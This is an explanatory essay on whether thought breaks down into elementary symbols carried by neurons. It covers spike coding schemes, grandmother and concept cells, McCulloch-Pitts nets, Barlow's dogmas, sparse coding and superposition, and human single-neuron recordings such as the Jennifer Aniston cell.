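# The neural code: does the mind break down into elementary symbols carried by neurons?

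## What is being asked: neurons, codes and symbols

The neural code is the relation between the electrical activity of nerve cells, or neurons, and what that activity carries information about. Most neurons signal to other neurons by sending brief, all-or-none pulses, called spikes, and researchers have been trying for a century to work out what the spikes stand for. One old answer is that thoughts, rather like written text, break down into elementary items (a person, a colour, a word), and that each item has its own neuron or small group of neurons. On this view, a full list of the items and their neurons would go a long way towards explaining thought.

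Nobody has such a list, and it is unclear whether one could exist. Cariani and Baker (2025) call the nature of neural coding arguably the most fundamental unsolved problem in neuroscience, and compare the field to biology before anyone had worked out the genetic code. The comparison is hopeful, because the genetic code turned out to be a short lookup table. Each three-letter stretch of DNA stands for one amino acid or for "stop", but the neural code may not be a table like this.

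### Spikes

A textbook neuron has branching dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, a cell body that combines them, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries the result away, sometimes over more than a metre. At the synapse, where the axon meets the next neuron, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes that neuron either more or less likely to fire.

The evidence that neurons signal with trains of spikes goes back to 1925, when the physiologist Edgar Adrian and his trainee Yngve Zotterman worked together in a Cambridge basement, as Matteo Carandini recounts in *The neural code at 100* (The Transmitter, 2026). Adrian and his earlier mentor, Keith Lucas, had already found that a current applied to a motor nerve made the muscle contract only above a minimum strength, and that a stronger current did not strengthen the contraction. Zotterman later recalled that he and Adrian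 knew they were "discovering a great secret of life".

In 1926, Adrian and Zotterman published recordings from a single nerve fibre. Its signals are a few microvolts high and last a few thousandths of a second, which put them out of reach of earlier instruments, as Adrian explained in his Nobel Lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932). Adrian connected a recording instrument to a valve amplifier, the technology of early radio. He and Zotterman then cut away a frog muscle piece by piece until it held only one sense organ, stretched it, and recorded the impulses in its one sensory fibre. Every impulse had the same size and duration, but their frequency rose from about 10 a second to 50 or more as the stretch increased. *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle* (Bewick and Banks, 2014) credits Adrian and Zotterman with discovering how almost all neurons communicate over long distances.

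The firing frequency depended on how fast the muscle was lengthening as well as on how far it had lengthened, so the muscle's length cannot be worked out from the frequency alone.

### Rate, timing and population codes

If all the spikes in a fibre are alike, the information has to lie in how many there are, when they occur, or which neurons they come from.

In a **rate code**, only the number of spikes in some window of time matters. The standard example is the frog's muscle, where a slight stretch produces 10 spikes a second and a strong one produces 50.

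In a **timing code**, information is carried by when spikes occur as well as by how many there are. Divide a tenth of a second into ten slots, each holding one spike or none. A readout (the operation by which downstream neurons, or an experimenter's decoder, extract information from activity) that only counts spikes can distinguish eleven cases, zero to ten. A readout that depends on which slots are full can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Real neurons are noisy and fall well short of that limit, but some do use timing. Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus (a structure important for memory) fire when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat runs through that place, the neuron's spikes come earlier and earlier in each cycle of a background rhythm, so their timing carries information about how far through the rat has got. Quanta Magazine's *Neurons Unexpectedly Encode Information in the Timing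 of Their Firing* (2021) covered the discovery of such a pattern in human brains.

Which neuron fires can matter more than how often or when it fires. Pressure on a closed eye makes people see light, because activity in the fibres from the eye normally means light. Physiologists call this a labelled line, and *The Neural Code*, a Radboud University course chapter, lists it alongside rate and temporal coding.

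A **population code** spreads information over several neurons. Suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes a second when a pattern moves straight up, and 20 when it moves 45 degrees to either side. A rate of 20 could then mean up-left or up-right. If a second neuron, which fires most for rightward motion, fires 20 spikes a second for up-right and none for up-left, the two rates together identify the direction, which neither could do alone. Adrian had already seen that as blood pressure rises, each fibre from the pressure sensor in the neck fires faster and more fibres start firing. He called the result a "composite message".

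### Tuning and representation

The two motion neurons in that example differ in their tuning, which is how a neuron's firing varies with some property of the stimulus, the action or the situation. Most recording experiments measure tuning. A good deal of confusion comes from assuming that a neuron tuned to faces therefore represents faces.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things an experimenter might show. Their example uses the ripeness of an apple (s), a neural response to the apple (r), and another property, such as its colour (n). Their measures come from information theory. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, and the mutual information I between two variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

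- **Sensitivity**, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- **Specificity**, I(s;r)/H(r), is the share of the response's variation that ripeness accounts for.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), is high when colour makes no difference to the response among apples of equal ripeness.
- **Functionality** is downstream effect: the brain uses the response, for instance in deciding whether to eat the apple.

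Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each range from 0 to 1, and invariance can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose half of a set of apples are ripe and half are red, independently, and a neuron fires 0 spikes a second for unripe green apples, 10 for unripe red, 20 for ripe green and 30 for ripe red. Its sensitivity to ripeness is 1 because you can tell from the firing rate whether an apple is ripe. Its specificity is 0.5 because the rate takes four equally likely values, which is two bits of variation, and ripeness accounts for one of those bits. Its invariance to colour is 0 because, among ripe apples, colour alone determines whether the rate is 20 or 30. If chance instead of colour determined whether the rate was 20 or 30 (and 0 or 10), sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, but invariance to colour would be 1.

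All of this depends on which other properties the experimenter varied. If the red apples in the laboratory are ripe and the green ones are not, a neuron that tracks only colour will look like a ripeness neuron. Pohl and colleagues' remedy is to use a variety that can be green when ripe, so that colour can be held fixed and the apparent information about ripeness disappears. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, goes further and argues that the coding metaphor is itself often misleading, because what a neuron supposedly encodes depends on experimental details that the code does not carry. In the motion example, 20 spikes a second means "up-left or up-right" only if the experimenter kept everything else that affects the neuron constant, such as the contrast of the pattern. The experimenter knows the contrast, but the rest of the brain has only the spikes, which do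 not carry it separately.

Functionality is the hardest of the four to establish, because it is causal. Activity that spills over into a neighbouring area may carry plenty of information about ripeness without affecting anything. The best test is to change the response directly and observe the effect. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which stimulating neurons tuned to a particular direction of motion biased subjects' reports towards that direction.

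Some researchers use the word "representation" more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) divides uses of the word in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into representation as information, as usable information, and as information that the system actually uses. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are in the first and loosest sense. The second sense requires that the information matter for the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could easily use. For example, the signals leaving the eye carry information about which object is in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing before a simple readout could extract it.

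The reductionist case needs the strictest sense of "representation", which is neural activity that carries information about something and that the brain uses downstream to stand for that thing. This sense also allows a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe someone in prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. Because the flip is perfectly regular, the visual activity carries as much information as before, so the loosest sense gives no basis for calling it a misrepresentation. The mistake appears only when the person acts on that activity.

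### One neuron or many

Representations can involve very different numbers of neurons. The table shows three ways six neurons can code four items, with the neurons always in the same order. A 1 means that a neuron fires and a 0 that it is silent.

| Item | Localist code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
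| House | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Apple | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |

In a localist code, one neuron or a dedicated group stands for only one item. In a sparse code, each item activates a small share of the neurons, and each neuron fires for few items (in a real brain the share would be far smaller than the two in six used here). In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. If an electrode records a spike from the first neuron, the localist code identifies the item as the grandmother. Under the distributed code, the item could be the grandmother or the dog, and only the activity of the other neurons can distinguish them. The sparse code is in between, since its first neuron fires only for the grandmother but its second also fires for the dog. The three codes lie along a continuum, and a real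 population may not fit neatly into any of them, especially as many neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depends on several variables at once.

The psychologist Simon Thorpe turned the electrode test into a definition in 1995. Under a local code, the activity of one unit can be read directly, while under a distributed code it can be read only by also checking what the rest of the network is doing. Roy (2012) quotes this definition in *A theory of the brain* and bases a defence of localist coding on it. Roy's only test of a localist cell is whether its activity means something on its own. He illustrates this with a 1981 computer model of reading by James McClelland and David Rumelhart, which has separate layers of units for pieces of letters, letters and words. The unit for T is active for many words, and each word involves several letter units, so the letter layer looks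 distributed when judged against words, but it is localist when judged against letters.

That seems right, and it means we can't say whether a code is localist until we specify which items we're asking about. It also makes Roy's conclusion, that localist coding is widespread in the brain, less dramatic than it sounds. Roy counts neurons in visual cortex tuned to edges at one angle, which do pass the test. Showing that *grandmother* has a neuron of its own would take much more evidence.

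The grandmother in these discussions started as a joke. Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told students a story about Alexander Portnoy, the mother-obsessed narrator of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. In the story, the fictional neurosurgeon Akakhi Akakhievitch has found cells that respond only to a person's mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upside down, or in a photograph or caricature. He removes all of Portnoy's. As the science writer Carl Zimmer (2009) retells it, the surgeon then asks about the blintzes Portnoy used to eat on Thursday nights, and Portnoy remembers that they were wonderful. With Portnoy cured, Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) dates the story to 1967, but Roth's novel came out in 1969, so the later date given in other accounts must be right. The story also had many mother cells, 18,000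 in Zimmer's version and several thousand in others, so the single neuron for one's grandmother is a later simplification.

The serious proposal came from the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in a 1967 book posited "gnostic units", neurons that fire only in the presence of a specific object or category. He argued from animal experiments and from agnosias, disorders in which people lose the ability to recognise some class of things after brain damage. He thought the damage had struck the area containing the relevant units. *Grandmother cells* (2016), a critical paper, notes that there are no reported cases of a patient who lost recognition of one highly familiar object and nothing else. This is a problem for the idea that a single neuron or a tight cluster represents each object, but much less of one if the work is spread over thousands of scattered cells, since no ordinary injury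 would destroy only those. Most of the modern argument is about concept cells, neurons in the human temporal lobe that fire to one person, place or thing across pictures and names.

### Symbols

A gnostic unit would be a kind of representation, and reductionists usually assume that it would also be a symbol, meaning a discrete, reusable item that stays the same in different combinations. The word "Mary" is a symbol because it is the same item in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and there is nothing halfway between "Mary" and "John".

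Adrian's muscle fibre falls short of this. Its firing carries information about stretch, which the frog's nervous system uses to control movement, so the firing is arguably a representation, unlike heart rate, which merely correlates with excitement. But the rate varies continuously from 10 to 50 impulses a second and contains no separate item that could be reused in a new combination. To show that a neuron carries a symbol, an experimenter has to show that it fires reliably to one thing, and that the same activity occurs, with the same significance, when that thing plays a different part in a different thought.

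Writers on neural coding sometimes call the spike the elementary symbol of the code. They are using "symbol" in a different sense, closer to a dot in Morse code. A spike has no content of its own, and ideas need not be discrete just because spikes are.

### Three claims

The idea that the mind breaks down into symbols carried by neurons contains three separate claims.

1. **The units claim**: mental content has elementary units.
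2. **The mapping claim**: those units map onto neurons, each onto one neuron or a small dedicated group.
3. **The explanation claim**: knowing the units and the mapping explains thought.

The units claim can be true while the mapping claim is false. Text in a computer is made of elementary units, the letters, but no single bit stands for a letter. In the usual encoding, "b" is 01100010 and "c" is 01100011, so they share seven of their eight bits. A brain could likewise hold discrete, reusable concepts as patterns over neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Evidence for a distributed code therefore counts against the mapping claim but not against the units claim. The same possibility arises in artificial neural networks, where a recognisable property often corresponds to a direction in the activity of many artificial neurons.

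The mapping claim can also be true while the explanation claim is false, as in the reading model that Roy uses. Every unit in it has a label, so the mapping is complete and localist by construction. But the labels alone do not explain why the model identifies a letter more easily inside a word than on its own. This happens because active letter units excite the units for words that contain them, the word units excite those letter units in return, and competing units inhibit one another. A defender of the explanation claim could answer that "knowing the mapping" should include knowing the connections and how activity flows through them. That version is much more plausible, but its explanation comes mostly from the connections and dynamics, and rather little from the list of symbols.

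## Formal arguments about how neurons could carry ideas

### Neurons as propositions

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, made an early and bold case for reductionism in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Spikes are all-or-none, so a neuron either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts therefore treated each neuron's firing as the proposition that the neuron's normal stimulus is present.

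McCulloch and Pitts's logical calculus rests on five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when at least a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, regardless of its earlier activity. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, so time can be divided into equal steps. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that step. The wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, whether a neuron fires at a given step depends on which neurons fired earlier, through some combination of "and", "or" and "not".

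McCulloch and Pitts use a sensory illusion as their example. If something cold touches the skin for a moment, people feel warmth, but if it stays there, they feel cold. Their neural net reproduces this with a heat receptor, a cold receptor, one neuron for each sensation, and two neurons in between.

| Neuron | Fires at a given step if, one step earlier, |
|---|---|
| A | the cold receptor fired |
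| B | A fired and the cold receptor did not |
| Heat sensation | the heat receptor or B fired |
| Cold sensation | A and the cold receptor both fired |

If the cold receptor fires only at step 0, A fires at step 1, B at step 2 (because the receptor has gone quiet), and the heat neuron at step 3. The cold neuron stays silent. If the receptor fires at steps 0 and 1, the receptor and A both fire at step 1, so the cold neuron fires at step 2. The net as written also makes the heat neuron fire briefly after a long cold stops, because B's inputs are then the same as at the end of a short one.

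McCulloch and Pitts proved that in nets without loops, every neuron's firing can be described by a logical formula of this kind. They also proved the converse, that a net exists for any such formula that is false when all the inputs are silent. It follows that for any pattern of activity over a set of neurons, except total silence, a net could include one more neuron that fires for that pattern and no other. A grandmother neuron is therefore always possible. It would fire only if all the cells the grandmother activates were firing, and any of the other cells in the set would inhibit it.

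They then concluded that if anyone ever analysed the mind into ultimate units, or "psychons", a psychon "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron". The relations between psychons would be those of two-valued logic, and a full specification of the net would contribute everything that psychology could achieve. Together, these statements make the units, mapping and explanation claims. The explanation claim is in its more plausible form because it requires the whole net, not just a list of labelled cells.

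The mapping claim is the weakest of the three. "No less than" a single neuron sets only a minimum size, so a psychon could take a thousand neurons. The idea that each neuron's firing has a content of its own also needs an extra assumption. The formula for the heat neuron is "heat, or a cold that has just stopped". If the firing stood for that, it would be accurate in both cases and there would be no illusion. Calling it an illusion assumes that the firing means heat, which is not part of the formula.

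The five assumptions are also false of real brains in important ways. Adrian's muscle fibre carried information in a continuously varying firing rate, and synapses change with learning. McCulloch and Pitts knew about learning and showed that a net with changeable synapses has an equivalent with fixed synapses and loops, but they insisted that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation. They also pointed out that many different nets can produce the same behaviour, so their theorems describe what neurons could do without establishing what they actually do.

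### A neuron for each word-sized event

By 1972 physiologists had spent two decades finding sensory neurons that fire to quite specific stimuli, and the British vision scientist Horace Barlow turned those findings into a doctrine. Barlow's paper *Single units and sensation* proposed five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. In paraphrase:

1. To understand the nervous system, look at interactions between cells, and not at anything larger or smaller.
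2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as they can.
3. Development and experience match each neuron's trigger feature, the thing that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a few of the very many high-level neurons, each of which stands for an event about as complex as the events that words name.
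5. A high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

Barlow's neurons differ slightly from grandmother cells because several fire at once, and what someone perceives depends on the combination, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on several words. Barlow also gave up two-valued logic by treating a neuron's firing rate as a degree of certainty. This could easily be wrong, because a visual neuron firing at half its top rate might be responding to a poor example of its feature or to a perfect example in bad light.

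David Marr, who developed an influential theory of vision, objected to Barlow's first dogma. In its longer wording, Barlow claimed that a description of what single nerve cells do, and how they influence one another, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding". Marr accepted that nothing else in the brain observes the cells' activity, but he argued that the dogma left out the computational theory, his term for an account of what the system computes and why. Someone could trace every transistor in a calculator without realising that it adds. Marr's objection is to Barlow's claim about explanation, so Barlow could still be right that neurons carry word-sized units.

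### Counting

The usual argument against giving every item its own neuron is that the neurons run out. Take 100 neurons, each either on or off.

| Code | Active neurons per item | Items it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | 1 | 100 |
| Sparse | 5 | 75,287,520 |
| Dense | any number, typically about half | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The middle figure is the number of ways to choose 5 neurons from 100, or (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). In a dense code, the extreme kind of distributed code, about half of the neurons are active for a typical item.

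Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, argues that the environment has far more distinguishable states than the cortex has neurons, so a localist code is inadequate for all but trivial tasks. That is surely right if an "item" is a whole state of the environment. It is much less damaging to Barlow, whose items are the size of words. A keyboard, which is Földiák's own example of a local code, has one key per character and can type any book. A billion neurons in dedicated groups of a thousand would cover a million items, and a scene could activate many groups together. (How such a code would keep "John loves Mary" apart from "Mary loves John" is a separate problem.)

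The same five active neurons out of 100 can represent one item in a sparse code or five items at once in a localist code, so counting patterns can't determine which code is in use. Counting does rule out a separate neuron for every scene, but there could still be a group of neurons for every familiar person.

Dense codes have far more capacity than anyone could use, so the brain would need very few neurons if capacity were all that mattered. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, estimate that about 40 extra neurons are enough to allow for all the moments in a lifetime. Forty on-or-off neurons can form about 1.1 trillion patterns, enough for a different one every few thousandths of a second over an 80-year life.

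### What each code costs

Földiák compares the codes on several other properties:

| | Localist | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations a simple memory can store | limited | high | low |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of damage | none | high | very high |
| Items held at once | unlimited | several | one |

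Learning speed depends on how simple a readout can be. Suppose a downstream neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a connection strength, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With a localist code, in which each item has its own neuron, it can learn to respond to any set of items in one trial each, by strengthening the connections from their neurons. But suppose four items are coded densely on two neurons, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the downstream neuron must fire only for 01 and 10. Each connection strength must then exceed the threshold by itself, but their sum must not, and the neuron must stay silent when it gets no input. No connection strengths satisfy all of these conditions, so the task needs another layer of neurons and a slower way of learning. Such problems are rarer with sparse codes.

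**Interference** occurs when items share neurons. If each item uses 5 of 100 neurons, two random items have no neuron in common 77% of the time. If each uses 50, two random items share about 25, so whatever the brain learns about one item transfers at about half strength to almost every other.

The same overlap also allows **generalisation**. In a localist code where each tiger has its own neuron, learning that one tiger is dangerous has no effect on the response to the next. But overlap only helps when it reflects real similarity. Földiák points out that a code could assign each item a random handful of neurons, or it could represent an item with neurons that stand for its meaningful properties. The two codes could be equally sparse, but only in the second would a new tiger activate some of the same neurons as the old one because both are tigers. Whether neurons stand for meaningful properties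 matters more than sparseness to the claim that they carry elementary symbols.

Localist codes can tolerate **noise** if each item has a dedicated group of neurons. An item carried by a single neuron is lost when that neuron dies, but Földiák notes that two copies of a unit with 99% reliability are together 99.99% reliable if they fail independently. The drawback is that the same number of neurons can then represent fewer items.

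Finally, a sparse code may have to represent several items at once. Two items in the 5-of-100 code activate up to 10 neurons, and those 10 contain 252 different sets of five, only two of which are really present. If the brain used all 75 million patterns, the other 250 would be "ghost" items, indistinguishable from the real ones. If it used a random 10,000 of them, the chance of even one ghost would be about 3%. A workable sparse code therefore has to leave most of its patterns unused, so 75 million is only an upper limit on the number of items it could represent.

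Firing spikes also uses energy, which favours having few active neurons. Together, these considerations make a good case that brains should use sparse codes, but "sparse" can mean anything from a handful of cells to several per cent of a large population, and the arguments don't establish how many neurons should be active.

### Learning a sparse code from photographs

Nobody has to design a sparse code by hand. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether sparseness by itself would produce units like those in the visual cortex. They modelled an image as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and adjusted both to minimise

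cost = (error in reconstructing the image) + λ × Σ S(aᵢ).

The function S penalises activity spread over many units more than the same activity concentrated in a few, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One version of S is the absolute value of aᵢ. S then sums to 1 for two units with activities of 1 and 0, and to about 1.41 for two units with activities of about 0.71 each, although both pairs have the same length as vectors.

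They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most patterns had become small edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Simple cells, a class of neurons in the primary visual cortex, have similar tuning. An older method, which looks for uncorrelated components without requiring sparseness, produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble any known cortical cell.

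This short recipe explains why a neuron might be tuned to an edge without assuming that the brain prefers edges. It did not reproduce the preference of some simple cells for one direction of motion, and edges are far simpler than a concept such as one's grandmother. The recipe also applies S to each unit separately, so it assumes from the start that sparseness matters at the level of individual units.

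### Superposition

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied sparse codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so the elements must overlap. Researchers on artificial networks call a similar arrangement superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activity space.

Activity space has one axis per neuron, so the state of two neurons is a point on a plane. If each feature has its own neuron, the plane holds two features, one along each axis. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, show how to fit three. Red can be the direction (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2), each 120 degrees from the other two. A colour is the sum of its red, green and blue parts.

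However, some colours land on the same point. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red and no green or blue, lands on (⅓, 0), and so does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. White, with all three at full strength, lands on (0, 0), the same point as black. But if each colour uses at most two of the three, no two colours share a point. This restriction, called sparseness, makes superposition possible.

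How much overlap is too much? Measure the overlap of two directions, each of length 1, by their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The classical condition, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, extend to trained networks, is that mixtures of up to K directions are distinguishable if the largest overlap between any two directions, μ, satisfies

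μ < 1/(2K − 1).

For K = 5 this is 1/9, so every pair of directions must be at least about 84 degrees apart. If two different mixtures of K directions gave the same point, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. The other directions in that combination would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, c, exactly. There are at most 2K − 1 of them, each has a coefficient no larger than c, and each overlaps that direction by at most μ, so they can cancel at most (2K − 1)μc. If μ is below 1/(2K − 1), this is less than c, so the two mixtures cannot give the same point.

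The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three colours overlap by ½, so they fail the test for K = 2, which requires an overlap of less than ⅓. Two-colour mixtures are still distinguishable because amounts of colour can't be negative. If they could, red plus green would be the same point as minus blue.

When there are many directions, they can't all be arbitrarily close to perpendicular. For n features and d neurons, Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a lower limit of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) on μ, the largest overlap between any two directions. This limit approaches 1/√d as the number of features grows. Guaranteeing that any five features can be read when active together requires overlaps below 1/9, which takes at least 81 neurons if the number of features is unlimited. If almost all mixtures must be readable, rather than every one, their theorems allow the number of active features to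 reach the order of d/log n instead of √d.

How well features can be recovered also depends on the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features that share a single dimension, one pushing the activity up and the other pushing it down. If both are rare, they seldom occur together, and a readout with a threshold can recover both almost perfectly by treating positive values as one feature and negative values as the other. A readout that only multiplies and adds leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. In some cases, computing with features stored this way provably takes more neurons than storing them.

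Superposition supports the units claim, since the colours are discrete, reusable elements. It counts against the mapping claim because neither neuron stands for any one colour.

### Which axes?

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, though. For example, one neuron might fire 20 spikes a second for ripe apples and another 20 for red ones. The four kinds of apple can be plotted as points, with one neuron's firing rate on each axis. Rotating the points by 45 degrees and shifting them so that no rate is negative gives a different pair of neurons, whose rates each depend on both ripeness and redness.

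| Apple | Ripe neuron | Red neuron | Mixed neuron 1 | Mixed neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Unripe red | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Ripe green | 20 | 0 | 14 | 28 |
| Ripe red | 20 | 20 | 28 | 14 |

Neither mixed neuron stands for ripeness or redness. But their firing rates add up to 42 for every ripe apple and 14 for every unripe one, and the difference between the rates identifies the red apples. The four points are exactly as far apart as before, so a downstream neuron that sums the rates can respond to ripeness as reliably as one that receives input from a dedicated ripeness neuron. With two features and two neurons, nothing is in superposition. Finding neurons with several unrelated meanings in a language model therefore doesn't establish superposition, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

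Cain (2026) notes in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that if a layer's activity is h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W, then the activity Dh with the matrix WD⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible matrix D. When Cain applied such a transformation to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between the representations of pairs of images, a standard measure of how alike they are, changed by 0.13 on average. Overlaps between feature directions also change, which affects the 1/(2K − 1) test, so Hu and colleagues measure overlap relative to the network's own activity instead of in raw coordinates. Whether two mixtures land on the same point doesn't depend on the coordinates.

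Some long-running disputes about the brain may arise partly from describing neural responses in different coordinates. *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026) argues that many coding properties depend on the variables chosen to describe the responses, and that apparently contradictory findings can often be reconciled as different views of the same population.

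Biology gives a defender of the mapping claim several reasons to prefer the neurons' own axes. Firing rates can't be negative. Without the shift, mixed neuron 2 would have to fire −14 spikes a second for an unripe red apple. If a population uses its full range of non-negative patterns, the only linear changes of coordinates that preserve that range are swapping neurons and rescaling their rates. Spikes also use energy. Averaged over the four apples, the dedicated pair fires 20 spikes a second in total and the mixed pair about 28, or 41% more for the same information. Finally, a neuron applies its threshold to its own summed input rather than to a rotated combination, so Cain's equivalence fails wherever the next step isn't linear.

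I expect these pressures to push neurons towards single features when features are few, independent and rarely active together, but the effect may be weak. A brain could tolerate the 41% increase if mixing made other computations easier, and if features outnumber neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Theory can't settle how strong the pull is, because that depends on how many features are active at once, what fraction of the cells fire for each, and whether downstream neurons respond to single cells or to sums over many, all of which have to be measured. McCulloch and Pitts made the same concession about their nets. Of all the nets that would produce a given behaviour, "only one in fact exists", and finding it requires recording from neurons.

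## Recording one neuron at a time

The most direct way to find out what a neuron's firing stands for is to put an electrode next to it, show the animal various things, and see which of them make the neuron fire. The usual tool is a microelectrode, a thin wire or glass tube that conducts only at its tip. The tip often picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, so software sorts the spikes by shape, which differs slightly between neurons. Researchers call a neuron they can isolate this way a single unit, and a mixture they can't separate a multi-unit.

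In 1959 Lettvin, who later told students the story of Portnoy's mother cells, published recordings from the frog's optic nerve with Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts. Some fibres barely reacted to changes in the light but fired strongly when a small dark object moved through their part of the frog's view. Flies fit that description, so the fibres became known as "bug detectors". In the same year David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the cat's visual cortex that fire to a bar or edge at one particular angle. They discovered this by accident when a cell that hardly reacted to the dots on their glass slides fired as they pushed a slide into the projector. The edge of the slide had cast a faint moving line. Physiologists called such cells feature detectors, and Barlow generalised from them in his dogmas.

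Further along the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, some cells fire much more to faces than to other things. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, a review from one of the groups that discovered these face cells, notes that many keep responding when a face changes position, size, contrast or lighting. Each face cell fires to many faces, but more to some than to others, so identity lies in the pattern over many cells. Even the label "face" is only roughly right. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes recordings from two macaques viewing natural scenes, in which face cells also fired to places where the body indicated a face should be, even if something else was there.

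### Electrodes in people

Recording single neurons in people requires surgery, so nearly all human data come from patients who need electrodes anyway. When drugs don't stop someone's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they implant electrodes for a week or so and wait for seizures. Researchers can add microwires to the electrode tips. Doctors choose the sites for medical reasons, and the sites often include the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby cortex.

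Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported the best-known result in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They recorded from eight patients in 21 sessions. They first showed about 94 pictures of famous people, landmark buildings, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it showed a human face. The team then identified the pictures that had made a unit fire, and showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in them. They counted a response only if a unit fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and its firing exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations.

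| | Units | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 100% |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 13% |
| Responded to different views of the same person or thing | 51 | 5% |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 | 0.8% |

(The team tested written names in only 18 of the 21 sessions, so the last figure is slightly too low.) The responsive units were highly selective, firing on average to 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three out of about 89.

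To decide whether a unit responded to one actress, for example, across different pictures of her, the team measured how well its spike counts separated those pictures from the rest. For any threshold number of spikes, the hit rate is the share of her pictures that reach it, and the false alarm rate is the share of other pictures that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it is the chance that a random picture of the actress evokes more spikes than a random picture of anything else, with ties counting half. It is about 0.5 for a unit that doesn't distinguish her and 1 for a unit that separates her pictures perfectly. A unit passed if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. The 51 units that passed had a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals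 and two to food items.

One unit in a patient's left hippocampus fired to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, with an average of almost five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It hardly fired to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not other images of Catwoman) and the words "Halle Berry". These words and pictures share no obvious visual feature.

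In a third example, a multi-unit fired to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. A representation in the strict sense must be able to be wrong, and this one seems to have been. But the two buildings presumably looked alike to the patient, and the multi-unit might have contained a separate neuron for each, so the case is only suggestive.

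Researchers later named such neurons concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that they were grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units fired to two different people or things, and the team had tested only a tiny share of what a patient could recognise. They also pointed out that if half an hour is enough to find a picture that drives a given cell, other pictures would probably drive it too.

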